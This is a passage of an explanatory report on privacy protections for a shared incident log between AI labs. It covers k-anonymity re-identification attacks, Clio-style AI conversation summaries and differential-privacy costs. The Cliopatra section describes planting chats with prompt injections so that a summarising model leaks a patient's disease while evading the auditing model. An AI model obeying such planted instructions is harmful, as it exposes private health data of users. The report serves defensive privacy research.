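Merging the three labs' rows before coarsening them would prevent the attack on Jonas. It wouldn't help if the pool published a second table the following quarter, or if Lab A had already published its own.

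### Undoing the coarsening

Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that an attacker can sometimes recover hidden values from the released table itself, in an attack he calls downcoding. It exploits software that tries to preserve detail by hiding no more than k-anonymity requires.

The table below adapts one of Cohen's examples to four accounts and k=2, with both columns as quasi-identifiers:

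| Account | True: uses API? | True: suspended? | Released: uses API? | Released: suspended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Hidden |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

If accounts 1 and 3 had the same suspension status, the software would have had no reason to hide it. So one of them was suspended and the other wasn't. The owner of account 3 knows that account 3 wasn't suspended, and therefore learns that the other API customer's account was.

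The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Suppose nine of ten accounts in a group are active only in office hours and one is active at night. The software has to widen the hours for all ten. A reader who knows that most accounts are active only in office hours can infer that one of the ten wasn't. With many columns, the pattern of widened values describes the unusual account.

Cohen proved that for any k there are data sets on which every tool of this type exposes a fixed share of the rows with near certainty. The attacker needs a table with many columns and rough knowledge of how the data are distributed. The attack works even when every column is treated as a quasi-identifier. In that case l-diversity and t-closeness are equivalent to k-anonymity, so they don't help either.

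*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) defends k-anonymity, arguing that this matters little in practice because real tools rarely hide only the minimum, which takes too much computation to find, and the extra coarsening and deletion can't be reversed. Cohen thinks the kind of minimality his argument needs is easy to compute, but he knew of no common tool that guaranteed it.

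An attack on ARX, a free program that hospitals and researchers use to anonymise records, has since weakened the defenders' case. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* (Chhillar, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) covers the program's option for coarsening some groups more than others. ARX forms one group at a time and prefers the finest ranges that satisfy k, so each choice gives clues about where the remaining records lie. The attack turns these clues into equations and lists every set of original values that could have produced the output. On clinic and hospital records, it reduced the number of possibilities by average factors of between 7 and 39,000, without any outside data. ARX's developers added a warning to their documentation in August 2025.

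These factors are less alarming than they sound. In the paper's example, a group of four records, each with three coarsened numbers, has about 2 × 10^20 possible readings, and dividing that by 39,000 still leaves about 5 × 10^15. The attack also works only on numerical columns and doesn't attach names to records. But it does show that even a popular tool's output can reveal more than it appears to.

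Cohen's practical demonstration used a different weakness. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students on edX, their online course platform, with k=5 to comply with US student-privacy law. They checked k-anonymity separately for 17 sets of columns. Sixteen of the sets each covered one course and contained a student's gender, birth year, country, enrolment and number of forum posts. The other set was the list of courses a student had taken.

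Nobody had checked the columns together, and when Cohen combined them, 33,925 students (7.1 per cent) were unique. Some of these students' records could match several people because many students had left their gender or birth year blank, but 9,125 were unique however the blanks were filled in. The publishers had made the list of courses 5-anonymous, but they then deleted rows while processing the other sets of columns, which left 245 students with a list that nobody else had.

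Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruitment service and searched for 135 students by the certificates they had earned. He found three, with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95 per cent, and could see that each had failed to complete another course. He couldn't confirm the matches because his university's ethics board had told him not to contact the students. Three out of 135 is a low rate, but experts following legal guidance had anonymized the data. A lab would repeat their mistake if it checked time and country together, and product and action together, but never all four.

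### Attackers who add rows

Anyone with an account can add a row to an incident log by asking a model for something it refuses, which is easier than adding a fake patient to a hospital database.

Suppose the pool releases a group only if it contains at least five accounts, and the groups have fixed boundaries. An attacker wants to know whether Lab C flagged a particular Icelander for biological misuse in the second half of March, and expects no other such flags in Iceland. The attacker opens four accounts that appear to be in Iceland and triggers the biological filter once with each:

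| | Lab C did not flag the Icelander | Lab C flagged the Icelander |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's accounts | 4 | 4 |
| Other accounts | 0 | 1 |
| Does the pool release the group? | No | Yes |
| What remains after the attacker removes the fakes | Nothing | One row, severity 4 |

The group's appearance is enough to expose the Icelander, and the severity score comes with it.

*Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) describes a similar attack on FLoC, a Google proposal for grouping web users with similar browsing histories so that advertisers would see only the group. In a small worked example, two fake users cause a group to split, leaving one real user alone with them. *STAR* (2021), which presents a system that reveals a value only after enough users report it, calls such attacks "an unavoidable consequence" of any system with a threshold. It proposes giving attackers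 less time to act. Researchers have also planted records to attack Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations, as the privacy blogger Ted recounts in *Research highlight*.

Raising k makes the attack harder, since k=1,000 requires 999 fake accounts. That would deter a curious colleague but not an operation like Moonshot's, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Labs could refuse to count new or unverified accounts towards k, but they would then lose many real incidents, because people who misuse models often use new accounts.

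### Is a large k with few columns enough?

The usual reply to these attacks is to publish only a few columns and choose a large k. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez make the best case for this approach. They point out that the 1/k limit on the probability of re-identification has a clear meaning at every k, and that a publisher only has to alter rows that don't already meet the k threshold. They agree that k-anonymity alone doesn't protect the sensitive column, so they recommend adding l-diversity or t-closeness.

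They also prefer a version called probabilistic k-anonymity, which directly caps an attacker's chance of linking a person to the right record at 1/k. A lab could meet it by randomly shuffling times and countries among the rows of each group. This would keep every column's totals exact and leave no coarsening to reverse. Shuffling wouldn't protect the South American group, though, because all five of its rows say "fraud".

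To see what large values of k cost, take five of the pool's categories. Fraud and biological misuse have the sizes given earlier, and the others are invented here. Assume 2.5 events per account, with all of an account's events in the same cell, and an even spread across labs, weeks and countries. The table shows which values of k each category survives, with the average number of accounts per cell in brackets:

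| Category | One total for 90 days | By lab and week | By lab, week and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10, 100 and 1,000 (120,000) | 10, 100 and 1,000 (3,077) | 10 only (62) |
| Harassment | 10, 100 and 1,000 (32,000) | 10 and 100 (821) | 10 only (16) |
| Malware | 10, 100 and 1,000 (6,000) | 10 and 100 (154) | None (3) |
| Extremism | 10 and 100 (800) | 10 only (21) | None (0.4) |
| Biological misuse | 10 only (16) | None (0.4) | None (0.01) |

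k-anonymity mostly works for common categories of incident. A weekly count of fraud at each lab would satisfy k=1,000, show a rising trend and reveal little about anyone. But biological misuse, where a single incident could matter most, can be reported only as one count for the whole quarter, and only at k=10.

A large k would also hide new methods of abuse while they are still rare. Suppose 60 accounts, 20 at each of three labs, start using a new jailbreak. Each lab might think its 20 accounts too few to mention, and labs pool their logs partly to find out that there are 60. At k=100, the pooled logs wouldn't show the jailbreak until it had spread to at least 100 accounts.

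Even a large cell can expose someone if the labs correct it. Suppose that Lab A's fraud count for one week is 3,077 accounts, and a revised table gives 3,076 after the lab reverses a ban. Both counts satisfy k=1,000. If no other correction affects that week, anyone who has read the user's post about winning an appeal knows that the lab had banned that user for fraud. Sweeney foresaw that successive releases of changing data could undo k-anonymity, and one of her remedies was to add new rows to the previous table without changing the old ones. In an incident log, that would mean keeping accusations the lab had withdrawn.

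## Do AI-written summaries of conversations protect the people in them?

Labs could share written descriptions of groups of conversations instead of rows, such as "requests for help writing fake invoices: 1,200 conversations". AI models seem to keep nearly all personal details out of these descriptions when nobody interferes with the process, but the protection can fail when an attacker adds their own conversations. The version labs use to catch abusers also leaves out two of the method's main safeguards.

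### From conversations to descriptions

The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described in *Clio*. It has five main stages:

1. Extract: a small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Cluster: a program converts the answers into lists of numbers and groups those with similar meanings.
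3. Drop small groups: the program discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Summarise: a larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, plus some from neighbouring clusters for contrast, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description.
5. Audit: another model grades each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the system removes those graded below 3.

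Suppose the Icelandic biologist's conversation went through these stages. The first might reduce it to "the user asked for help interpreting experiments on fish viruses", and the fourth might merge it with 80 others under "Explain laboratory methods in animal virology". The colleague from Reykjavik would learn only that such a group exists. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a lab could easily afford one every week.

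Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply a formal rule such as k-anonymity to free-text output, so they relied on several imperfect layers of protection. They tested the result on 5,000 Claude conversations. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations contained private information (a grade of 1 or 2), compared with about 1.5 per cent after the extraction stage. Nearly all the cluster descriptions got a 5, a few got a 4 and none got a lower grade.

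The result depends on the accuracy of the auditing model that did the grading. It classified 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had made the bad examples by inserting fictional private details into harmless descriptions. That tests whether the auditor can spot details that look private, but it doesn't include deliberate attempts to fool it. The sample was also small, at about 50 descriptions if the 5,000 conversations formed clusters averaging 100, as the researchers assumed in their cost estimate. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6 per cent.

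### The safety version

Anthropic also uses Clio to find abuse. In one case it revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Other runs exposed people reselling access to Claude. Anthropic used the system to watch for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections. Comparing clusters with the company's safety classifiers also showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics.

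A shared incident log is supposed to reveal safety-related patterns. But when Anthropic runs Clio for safety purposes, it skips both the minimum cluster size and the audit, and authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts, according to Tamkin and colleagues. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio". The leakage tests don't cover this version, and Anthropic protects users by restricting who can see the results.

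A lab could share the output of the research version, but that output would leave out much of what other labs want to know. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find an isolated example of extreme misuse. With a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster, the example pool's 40 biological events would disappear even if they all landed in the same cluster. Clio also doesn't support analysis by location, so it couldn't show that a scam was spreading from one country to another.

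The descriptions can be unfair to the people they cover, too. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they tend to put conversations in the worst light, partly because the prompts favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, and about 3 per cent don't clearly belong in theirs. If someone works out that a neighbour's conversation is in a cluster, they will link the neighbour to a label that describes the cluster's worst conversations.

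### When summaries quote their sources

A badly designed summary can leak private information without any attacker. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60 per cent of them. A simple program grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting messages from it.

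Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 (96 per cent) had at least one of those strings in their description, although only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings appeared in total. Almost every published description would therefore have exposed somebody, even though few people would have been exposed overall.

Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleted any text that matched a list of patterns. Nothing leaked, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. But the patterns covered the planted strings themselves, so the test was easy to pass. Mehta notes that pattern matching would miss a description such as a developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup on a certain date.

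Clio's models paraphrase, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't apply to them. It would apply to a lab that attached a few typical prompts to each cluster to help other labs recognise the technique, a natural step when sharing incidents.

### An attacker who adds conversations

In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what happens when somebody does interfere. They built a local copy of Clio and invented 100 patients, each with an age, a gender, symptoms and one of 47 diseases. A model wrote a realistic chat for each patient, in which the patient or a relative asked for medical advice. The researchers then hid one patient's chat at a time among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI assistants.

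The attacker knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and has the list of possible diseases. The attacker wants to learn which disease the patient has, and can read the published descriptions and add chats.

The attacker adds chats that resemble the patient's, so the clustering stage tends to group them together. The number of added chats is one below the minimum cluster size, so the cluster normally survives only if the patient's chat joins it, as with the four fake Icelandic accounts in the k-anonymity example. The added chats also contain instructions for the models that process them, a technique called prompt injection. These instructions lead the summarising model to include the patient's details in the description.

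The extraction stage often failed to remove sensitive information. With Claude models, the disease remained in 49 of the 100 chats and the patient's gender in 53. This is probably because the model was instructed to remove identifying information, and a disease doesn't identify anyone by itself.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct disease, guessing when the summaries didn't help | Chats for which a cautious attacker gave an answer | Cautious answers that were right |
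|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |

Someone guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22 per cent of the time. The attacker in the first column of results used a language model to interpret the descriptions. The cautious attacker used a plain text search and made no guess when the search found nothing.

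The cautious results matter more for privacy. With Claude models, the attacker named a disease for 17 patients and was right about all 17, whereas a guesser would have been right about four. With so few cases, the true precision could be somewhat below 100 per cent, but an attacker would still have good reason to believe the answer.

Clio's auditor missed every successful extraction, even though the descriptions contained a patient's age, gender or symptoms along with the disease. An auditor with access only to the text can't account for what an attacker already knows about the patient. "A woman of 52 with chest pain" describes many people, but a relative might recognise her. The researchers also disguised the attack to make the description look like an ordinary request on another subject. With Claude models, the share of descriptions that mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms fell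 from 100 to about 15 per cent, and the cautious attacker still got answers for 25 per cent of patients, compared with 26 per cent without the disguise. A human reviewer would have had little reason to remove the disguised descriptions.

Larger data sets give more protection, since the attacker's chats are less likely to end up with the right one. The disguise test and the one below used new patients and an attacker who knew five symptoms:

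| Conversations in the data set | Correct disease, guessing when the summaries didn't help | Patients whose disease a cautious attacker could name |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 2% |

Guessing alone was right about 50 per cent of the time here, so at 100,000 conversations the attack hardly improves the average success rate. But that average does not show that two patients in 100 were still exposed, and that the attacker knew which two.

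The attack also gets weaker if the attacker doesn't know the minimum cluster size. When the researchers added 1,000 chats instead of 49 to the largest data set, those chats landed in the same cluster as 9 per cent of the patients. The summarising model reads only about 50 answers from each cluster, so the patient's answer would be among them about 5 per cent of the time. Together, these rates mean the attack would succeed in fewer than one in 200 attempts.

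Annamalai and colleagues ran these tests on a copy of Clio, with invented patients who each described their illness in a single chat. They used Claude Haiku 3 for extraction and Sonnet 4.5 for summaries. Newer models may resist planted instructions better.

### Does Anthropic need a stronger guarantee?

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, criticises Anthropic for calling Clio privacy-preserving without saying what kind of attacker it protects against. He points out that nobody would take a new cryptographic protocol seriously without that information. Tamkin and colleagues considered the risks that personal details might slip through and that a description might expose a whole community, but not the risk of an attacker planting conversations. Google's Urania, which adds differential privacy to a similar process, resisted this attack much better.

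Desfontaines also concedes that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice. As far as he knew, Anthropic wasn't publishing the data, it probably had reasonable security, and it analysed only a sample of conversations. He objects that Anthropic presented the design as private in itself, which implied that it would stay safe under looser conditions.

Those conditions have since loosened. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) announced that three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, had run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only descriptions and counts, which Anthropic then released publicly.

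According to Anthropic's appendix, staff read every cluster description before sharing it as an extra precaution, and they edited or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters in each study. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to re-identify users from the results and failed. They came closest when they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

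The Imperial team worked from finished descriptions, so it couldn't have tried the attack in *Cliopatra*. Anthropic considered planted conversations separately and judged the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act. The planted chats would also have to get through random sampling, clustering and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the dates and questions in advance. They also say malicious users already reportedly send AI companies huge numbers of automated conversations.

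Anthropic's position is the stronger one for its own studies, mainly because they sample conversations. If a study uses one conversation in 1,000, the target's chat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, and the attacker can't raise that chance by planting more chats.

A shared incident log would lose most of that protection. Labs would want to include every incident, so they wouldn't sample. They would probably publish on a regular schedule, so an attacker would know the dates. Flagged conversations are also far fewer than ordinary ones, and the attack worked best on small data sets. Human reviewers would still help, but Anthropic's reviewers withheld the descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, which are among the details other labs would most want.

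### Several labs, the same users

Anthropic argues that combining its studies wouldn't help an attacker, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. It says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. If several labs each published weekly descriptions of all their incidents, they would come close to doing both, since the same people would appear at several labs and in several weeks. Nobody appears to have tested this, so any estimate of the likely effects has to rely on the results for one lab.

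A leak at one lab could help someone attack another. In *Cliopatra*, a cautious attacker who knew one symptom could name the disease of 17 per cent of patients, compared with 26 per cent for one who knew five. The two tests used different patients, so the comparison is rough, but other model families showed the same tendency. If Lab A's descriptions revealed a few more details about somebody, the attacker could use them to plant more convincing chats at Lab B.

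Distinctive wording would also let readers match descriptions across labs. A criminal group that ran the same tool on three companies' models might leave the same odd phrase in three sets of descriptions, the sort of connection labs hope to find. A small company with its own internal software could leave the same kind of trace, and removing unusual phrases would hide both the company and the criminal group.

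Minimum cluster sizes would protect fewer people than they appear to. The labs in the example pool choose their account codes separately, so a cluster of 50 accounts could represent as few as 17 people if each had an account at all three labs. If each lab applied the minimum separately, the new jailbreak in the k-anonymity example would fall below it at all three, because its 60 accounts were split among them.

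To find those 60 accounts, the labs would have to combine their data before clustering, which means sharing the short answers that the extraction stage writes about each conversation. In Anthropic's test, about 1.5 per cent of those answers still contained private information. At that rate, a pool of 1,000,000 events with one answer each would include 15,000 answers containing private information. The real number could be higher, because flagged conversations about scams and surveillance often discuss particular victims. Each answer would also describe one person's conversation, so an attacker could try to identify that person with the same search agents that identified some of Anthropic's interviewees.

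## What would differential privacy guarantee for incident counts, and at what cost?

Labs could publish counts of incidents instead of rows or descriptions. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of each possible published result, usually by adding random noise to every count. In the example pool, the noise would barely affect a quarterly total of 300,000 fraud events, but it would change the total of 40 biological events by about a third. In a weekly table, the noise would be much larger than the biological counts.

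### The definition

Take two copies of the pooled log that are identical except that one includes a particular account and the other leaves it out. A publishing procedure, M, turns a log into a result with some randomness, so running it twice on the same log can give two different answers. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of logs D₁ and D₂ and every set of possible results S:

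P[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two logs swapped. If δ is zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the account in the log as without it, where ε is the privacy budget. The factor e^ε is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5.

Suppose an attacker has a method for deciding from the published table whom to accuse. If the method would accuse the Reykjavik biologist 1 time in 100 when Lab C leaves the biologist's account out of the pool, then at ε = 1 it would accuse the biologist at most 2.7 times in 100 when the account is included.

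The extra term δ allows a small chance of a worse failure. Near and Darais (2023) warn that if δ is larger than one divided by the number of people, a procedure can meet the definition while publishing one randomly chosen person's full record. Their *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* was a draft from the US standards agency NIST and became final in March 2025. In a pool of 400,000 accounts, even a δ of one in a million would permit a procedure that published a random account's record 40 per cent of the time. No standard method does this, and simple noisy counts don't need δ. Counts need it when the data determine which categories appear.

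### What an attacker can conclude

An attacker starts with some belief about a target, based on a forum post, a colleague's memory, a breach dump or even every other row in the log. By Bayes' rule, the published result can multiply the odds of that belief by at most e^ε. Auxiliary data can make the starting belief as strong as you like, but it can't increase what the table adds. Labs therefore don't have to guess which columns outsiders know, as they do with k-anonymity. For a starting belief p:

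highest belief afterwards = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε))

| ε | Starting belief 1% | Starting belief 10% | Starting belief 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 3 | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, proved that, conversely, when δ is zero, any procedure that keeps every attacker within these bounds and the matching lower bounds must be differentially private. Critics often object that the guarantee limits a ratio, so it treats a rise from one in a million to two in a million like a rise from 40 to 80 per cent, although only the second would worry most people. Kazan and colleagues showed that the guarantee also limits the absolute rise. At ε = 1, an attacker's belief can rise by at most about 24 percentage points, which happens when it goes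 from 38 to 62 per cent.

The bounds also hold if an attacker plants rows in the log. An attacker who opens four fake accounts in Iceland knows four of the rows, and the definition of differential privacy already covers an attacker who knows every row except the target's.

According to Near and Darais, the current consensus is that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values up to 20, but how much protection those values provide is unsettled. The table suggests they provide very little, though it may be too pessimistic. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single pair of numbers (ε, δ) with the full trade-off between an attacker's false accusations and missed targets. This gives one limit that covers singling out a person's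 record, guessing a hidden attribute and reconstructing a whole record.

They applied their method to state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which has an ε of 10.6. Under the standard calculation, an attacker's success rate could rise by more than 99 percentage points. Their method limits the rise to 52 points in the worst case, and to less than 0.001 points for an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000. They estimate that publishers who use it could add about 20 per cent less noise for the same risk.

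Kulynych and colleagues warn that a publisher can make the risk look small by assuming that attackers start out knowing almost nothing. This is a danger for incident logs. Biological misuse accounts for one event in 25,000 in the example pool, and an attacker who started from that probability would end at no more than one in 9,200 at ε = 1. But the biologist's colleague knows the biologist's occupation and so starts from a much higher probability.

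### Repeated releases

If a lab publishes two tables with separately drawn noise, the chance of seeing both results is the product of their individual chances. The two factors of e^ε multiply to e^(2ε), so the privacy budgets add. Ted's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* gives this proof in three lines.

K-anonymity has no comparable rule, so two 5-anonymous tables could expose Jonas, the Swedish user with accounts at two labs. If each lab had published a differentially private table at ε = 1, the co-worker's belief about Jonas could have risen from 50 per cent to at most 88 per cent. That is weaker protection than either table gives alone, but the limit is known in advance. The same is true when Lab A reverses a ban and republishes its table. The lab draws new noise, so subtracting one table from the other doesn't reveal the change, but the second table uses up more of the privacy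 budget.

Frequent publication weakens the privacy guarantee because the ε values add up. With a weekly table at ε = 1, an account that appeared in every table would reach a total of 52 in a year, which guarantees almost nothing. For many small releases, a more careful formula, quoted by Kazan and colleagues, gives a lower total. For 365 daily tables at ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives 3.65, and the formula gives 1.04 if the labs accept a δ of one in a million. However, each daily table would need 100 times as much noise as a single table at ε = 1.

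### A quarterly release from the example pool

Suppose the three labs want to publish the number of events in each of the 20 risk categories for the 90 days. They must first choose the unit of privacy, meaning what the guarantee covers, and the natural choice is an account. Because one account could have thousands of events, the labs cap each account at 10 events across the whole table and discard the rest.

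Adding or removing one account can now change the published counts by at most 10 in total, a limit called the table's sensitivity. The labs then add Laplace noise to each count, a random number that is as likely to be negative as positive and is usually close to zero. With a scale of 10/ε, the probability of a given noise value falls by a factor of e^(ε/10) for each unit away from zero. One account can shift the counts by at most 10, so it can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

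At ε = 1 the scale is 10. The standard deviation is about 14, and 95 per cent of the time the noise is between −30 and 30. It is the same for every count, whatever the count's size. The next table shows the standard deviation as a share of the true count, using the categories from the k-anonymity example and assuming that events are spread evenly:

| Category (events in 90 days) | One total | By lab and week | By lab, week and country |
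|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (300,000) | 0.005% | 0.2% | 28% |
| Harassment (80,000) | 0.02% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Malware (15,000) | 0.1% | 4% | 550% |
| Extremism (2,000) | 0.7% | 28% | 4,100% |
| Biological misuse (40) | 35% | 1,400% | 210,000% |

More detail doesn't increase the noise in each cell, because the cap of 10 applies to the whole table, but it does make the counts smaller. Each column assumes that the labs publish only that table. To publish all three within a total budget of 1, they would have to split the budget evenly, which would triple the noise.

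The quarterly biological total could plausibly come out anywhere between 10 and 70, which is enough to show that biological misuse is rare but not whether it has doubled since the previous quarter. Split by lab and week, the 40 events average about one per cell across 39 cells, and the noise makes nearly half of the published counts negative. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 39 cells to 5 per cent, a reader would have to ignore counts below about 60. A single lab could therefore have more biological events in one week than the whole pool normally has in a quarter, and readers couldn't reliably detect it from the table.

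Near and Darais caution that replacing negative counts with zeros distorts the results, though labs may be tempted to do it because negative counts look like mistakes. In the weekly table, replacing them with zeros would remove the negative errors and keep the positive ones, so the 39 biological cells would add up to about 216 events on average instead of 40.

Most people in the pool get much stronger protection than ε = 1 suggests. An account with one event can change the table by only 1, and the noise is designed to hide a change of 10, so the account's effective ε is 0.1. An attacker who was 50 per cent sure that such an account was in the log could become at most 52 per cent sure. An account with 10 or more fraud events gets only the stated protection. If it is in the log, an attacker who starts at 50 per cent will reach the 73 per cent limit about half the time.

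### What the cap hides

Suppose one criminal campaign used 500 accounts, and each tripped the fraud filter 200 times. The campaign would account for 100,000 of the 300,000 fraud events, but a cap of 10 events per account would reduce its share to 5,000. The published fraud total would be about 205,000, which is 32 per cent too low, an error thousands of times larger than the noise. The cap removes the most events from the accounts that labs most want to know about. If labs keep the first 10 events from each account, the campaign will also seem to stop after a few days. Choosing the 10 at random avoids that.

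Raising the cap to 200 would restore the missing events but increase the standard deviation to 283, seven times the biological total. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple rule for balancing the two errors. Raising the cap by one adds 1/ε of noise, on average, to each cell in the table, and recovers one event from every account still above the cap. The rule is therefore to raise the cap until the number of accounts above it falls to the number of cells divided by ε. Liu and colleagues proved that this gives a total error of at most twice the smallest that any cap could achieve.

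With 20 categories and ε = 1, the rule sets the cap at the number of events from the twentieth most active account, which is at least 200 in the campaign example. The rule minimises the total error over all categories, and fraud accounts for most of that error, so the rule would make the biological count less accurate to improve the fraud count.

Labs also can't publish the twentieth most active account's activity level as the cap, because that would reveal something about the account. They have to estimate the cap with differential privacy, which uses some of the privacy budget. Liu and colleagues found that a small amount of the budget was enough in their experiments. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on measuring online advertising, describes a method that chooses a new cap each day from a noisy estimate of how active people are.

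Counting accounts instead of events works much better for rare categories. If each account is counted once, in one category, the sensitivity is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, or 9 per cent of the 16 accounts behind the biological events. The labs would lose the number of attempts per account, and they would have to choose a category for accounts with several kinds of flag. They could publish both event and account counts by splitting the privacy budget between them.

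### Categories that nobody listed in advance

The 20 risk categories are fixed, so the labs can publish a noisy count for each, including those with no events. But a new jailbreak isn't on any list before someone uses it. If the table gained a row as soon as one account used the jailbreak, the new row would reveal that account, no matter how noisy its count was. *Plume* (2022), which describes Google's system for private statistics, notes that listing every possible category doesn't solve this, since there may be too many and the empty ones would fill the table with noise.

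The usual remedy is to add noise to each new category's count and publish it only if the result passes a threshold. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) traces this method to 2009 work on publishing search queries, and describes later versions that lower the threshold and so reveal more categories. Some risk remains that a category used by one account will pass by luck, and δ is the limit on that risk. For a cap of C events per account, Liu and colleagues give the threshold as:

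threshold = C + (C ÷ ε) × ln(C ÷ 2δ)

With a cap of 10, ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the threshold is about 164 events. In the k-anonymity example, 60 accounts, 20 at each lab, had started using a new jailbreak. At 2.5 events each, they would produce 150 events, and the jailbreak would have a 12 per cent chance of appearing in the table.

Counting accounts also helps here. If the labs set aside ε = 0.5 for new jailbreaks and count each account once, towards one jailbreak only, the threshold falls to about 27 accounts. The 60 accounts in the pool would almost certainly pass it, but 20 accounts at a single lab would have a 1 per cent chance of passing, so the labs would need to pool their counts to discover the jailbreak. Setting aside this ε would leave only 0.5 for the main table of events, and the standard deviation of the biological total would rise from 35 to 71 per cent.

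### One person with several accounts, and organisations

The unit of privacy can matter more than ε. Near and Darais illustrate this with a customer who buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sells in a month. If the guarantee covers only single purchases, an attacker may still be able to tell that this customer bought hundreds of lattes rather than a few. In an incident log, a guarantee for single events at ε = 1 would amount to ε = 7 for an account with seven events. The table shows what different units would cost in the example pool:

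| What the guarantee covers at ε = 1 | Most events it can hide | Standard deviation | As a share of the 40 biological events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event | 1 | 1.4 | 4% |
| One account | 10 | 14 | 35% |
| One person with up to three accounts | 30 | 42 | 106% |
| One customer organisation | 2,000 | 2,828 | 7,100% |

In the third row, the person has one account at each lab. Since the labs can't link the accounts, each applies its own cap, and the person can contribute up to 30 events. If the labs add only enough noise to protect single accounts, the guarantee for this person weakens to ε = 3, and an attacker's belief could rise from 1 per cent to 17 per cent, or from 50 per cent to 95 per cent. The labs can either triple the noise for everyone or accept weaker protection for people with several accounts. Matching accounts across companies would let them apply a joint cap, but it would also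 link records they had kept separate.

Time limits can weaken the unit in the same way. If the cap resets every quarter, a person who trips a filter in all four quarters has used a budget of 4 by the end of the year. Near and Darais note that a monthly limit protects what somebody does in one month but not a habit that continues from month to month.

Organisations are harder to protect because they differ so much in size. A business that runs its customers' conversations through the API might have 2,000 flagged events, while most accounts have one or two. To hide the business completely, the labs would have to add enough noise to cover all 2,000. The fraud total would then have an error of about 1 per cent, but the extremism total would be unusable. If the labs instead capped the business at 10 events, like everyone else, they would discard nearly all its data.

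Economic statistics have the same difficulty. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025), a paper on US employment records, gives the example of the Disneyland Resort in California, which has about 36,000 employees. Adding enough noise to hide the resort would make the region's employment figures meaningless, but competitors could work out the resort's size almost exactly if the noise were only enough to hide one employee.

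One compromise is to give large organisations a weaker guarantee. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) splits each large record into smaller pieces and adds only enough noise to protect a piece, so an organisation's privacy loss grows with its size. The method publishes the formula for the loss but not its value for any organisation. A business can use the formula and its own figures to work out how well it is protected. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) finds that the largest businesses can suffer an unacceptable privacy loss under this approach, and proposes methods in which the loss grows more slowly than the business does.

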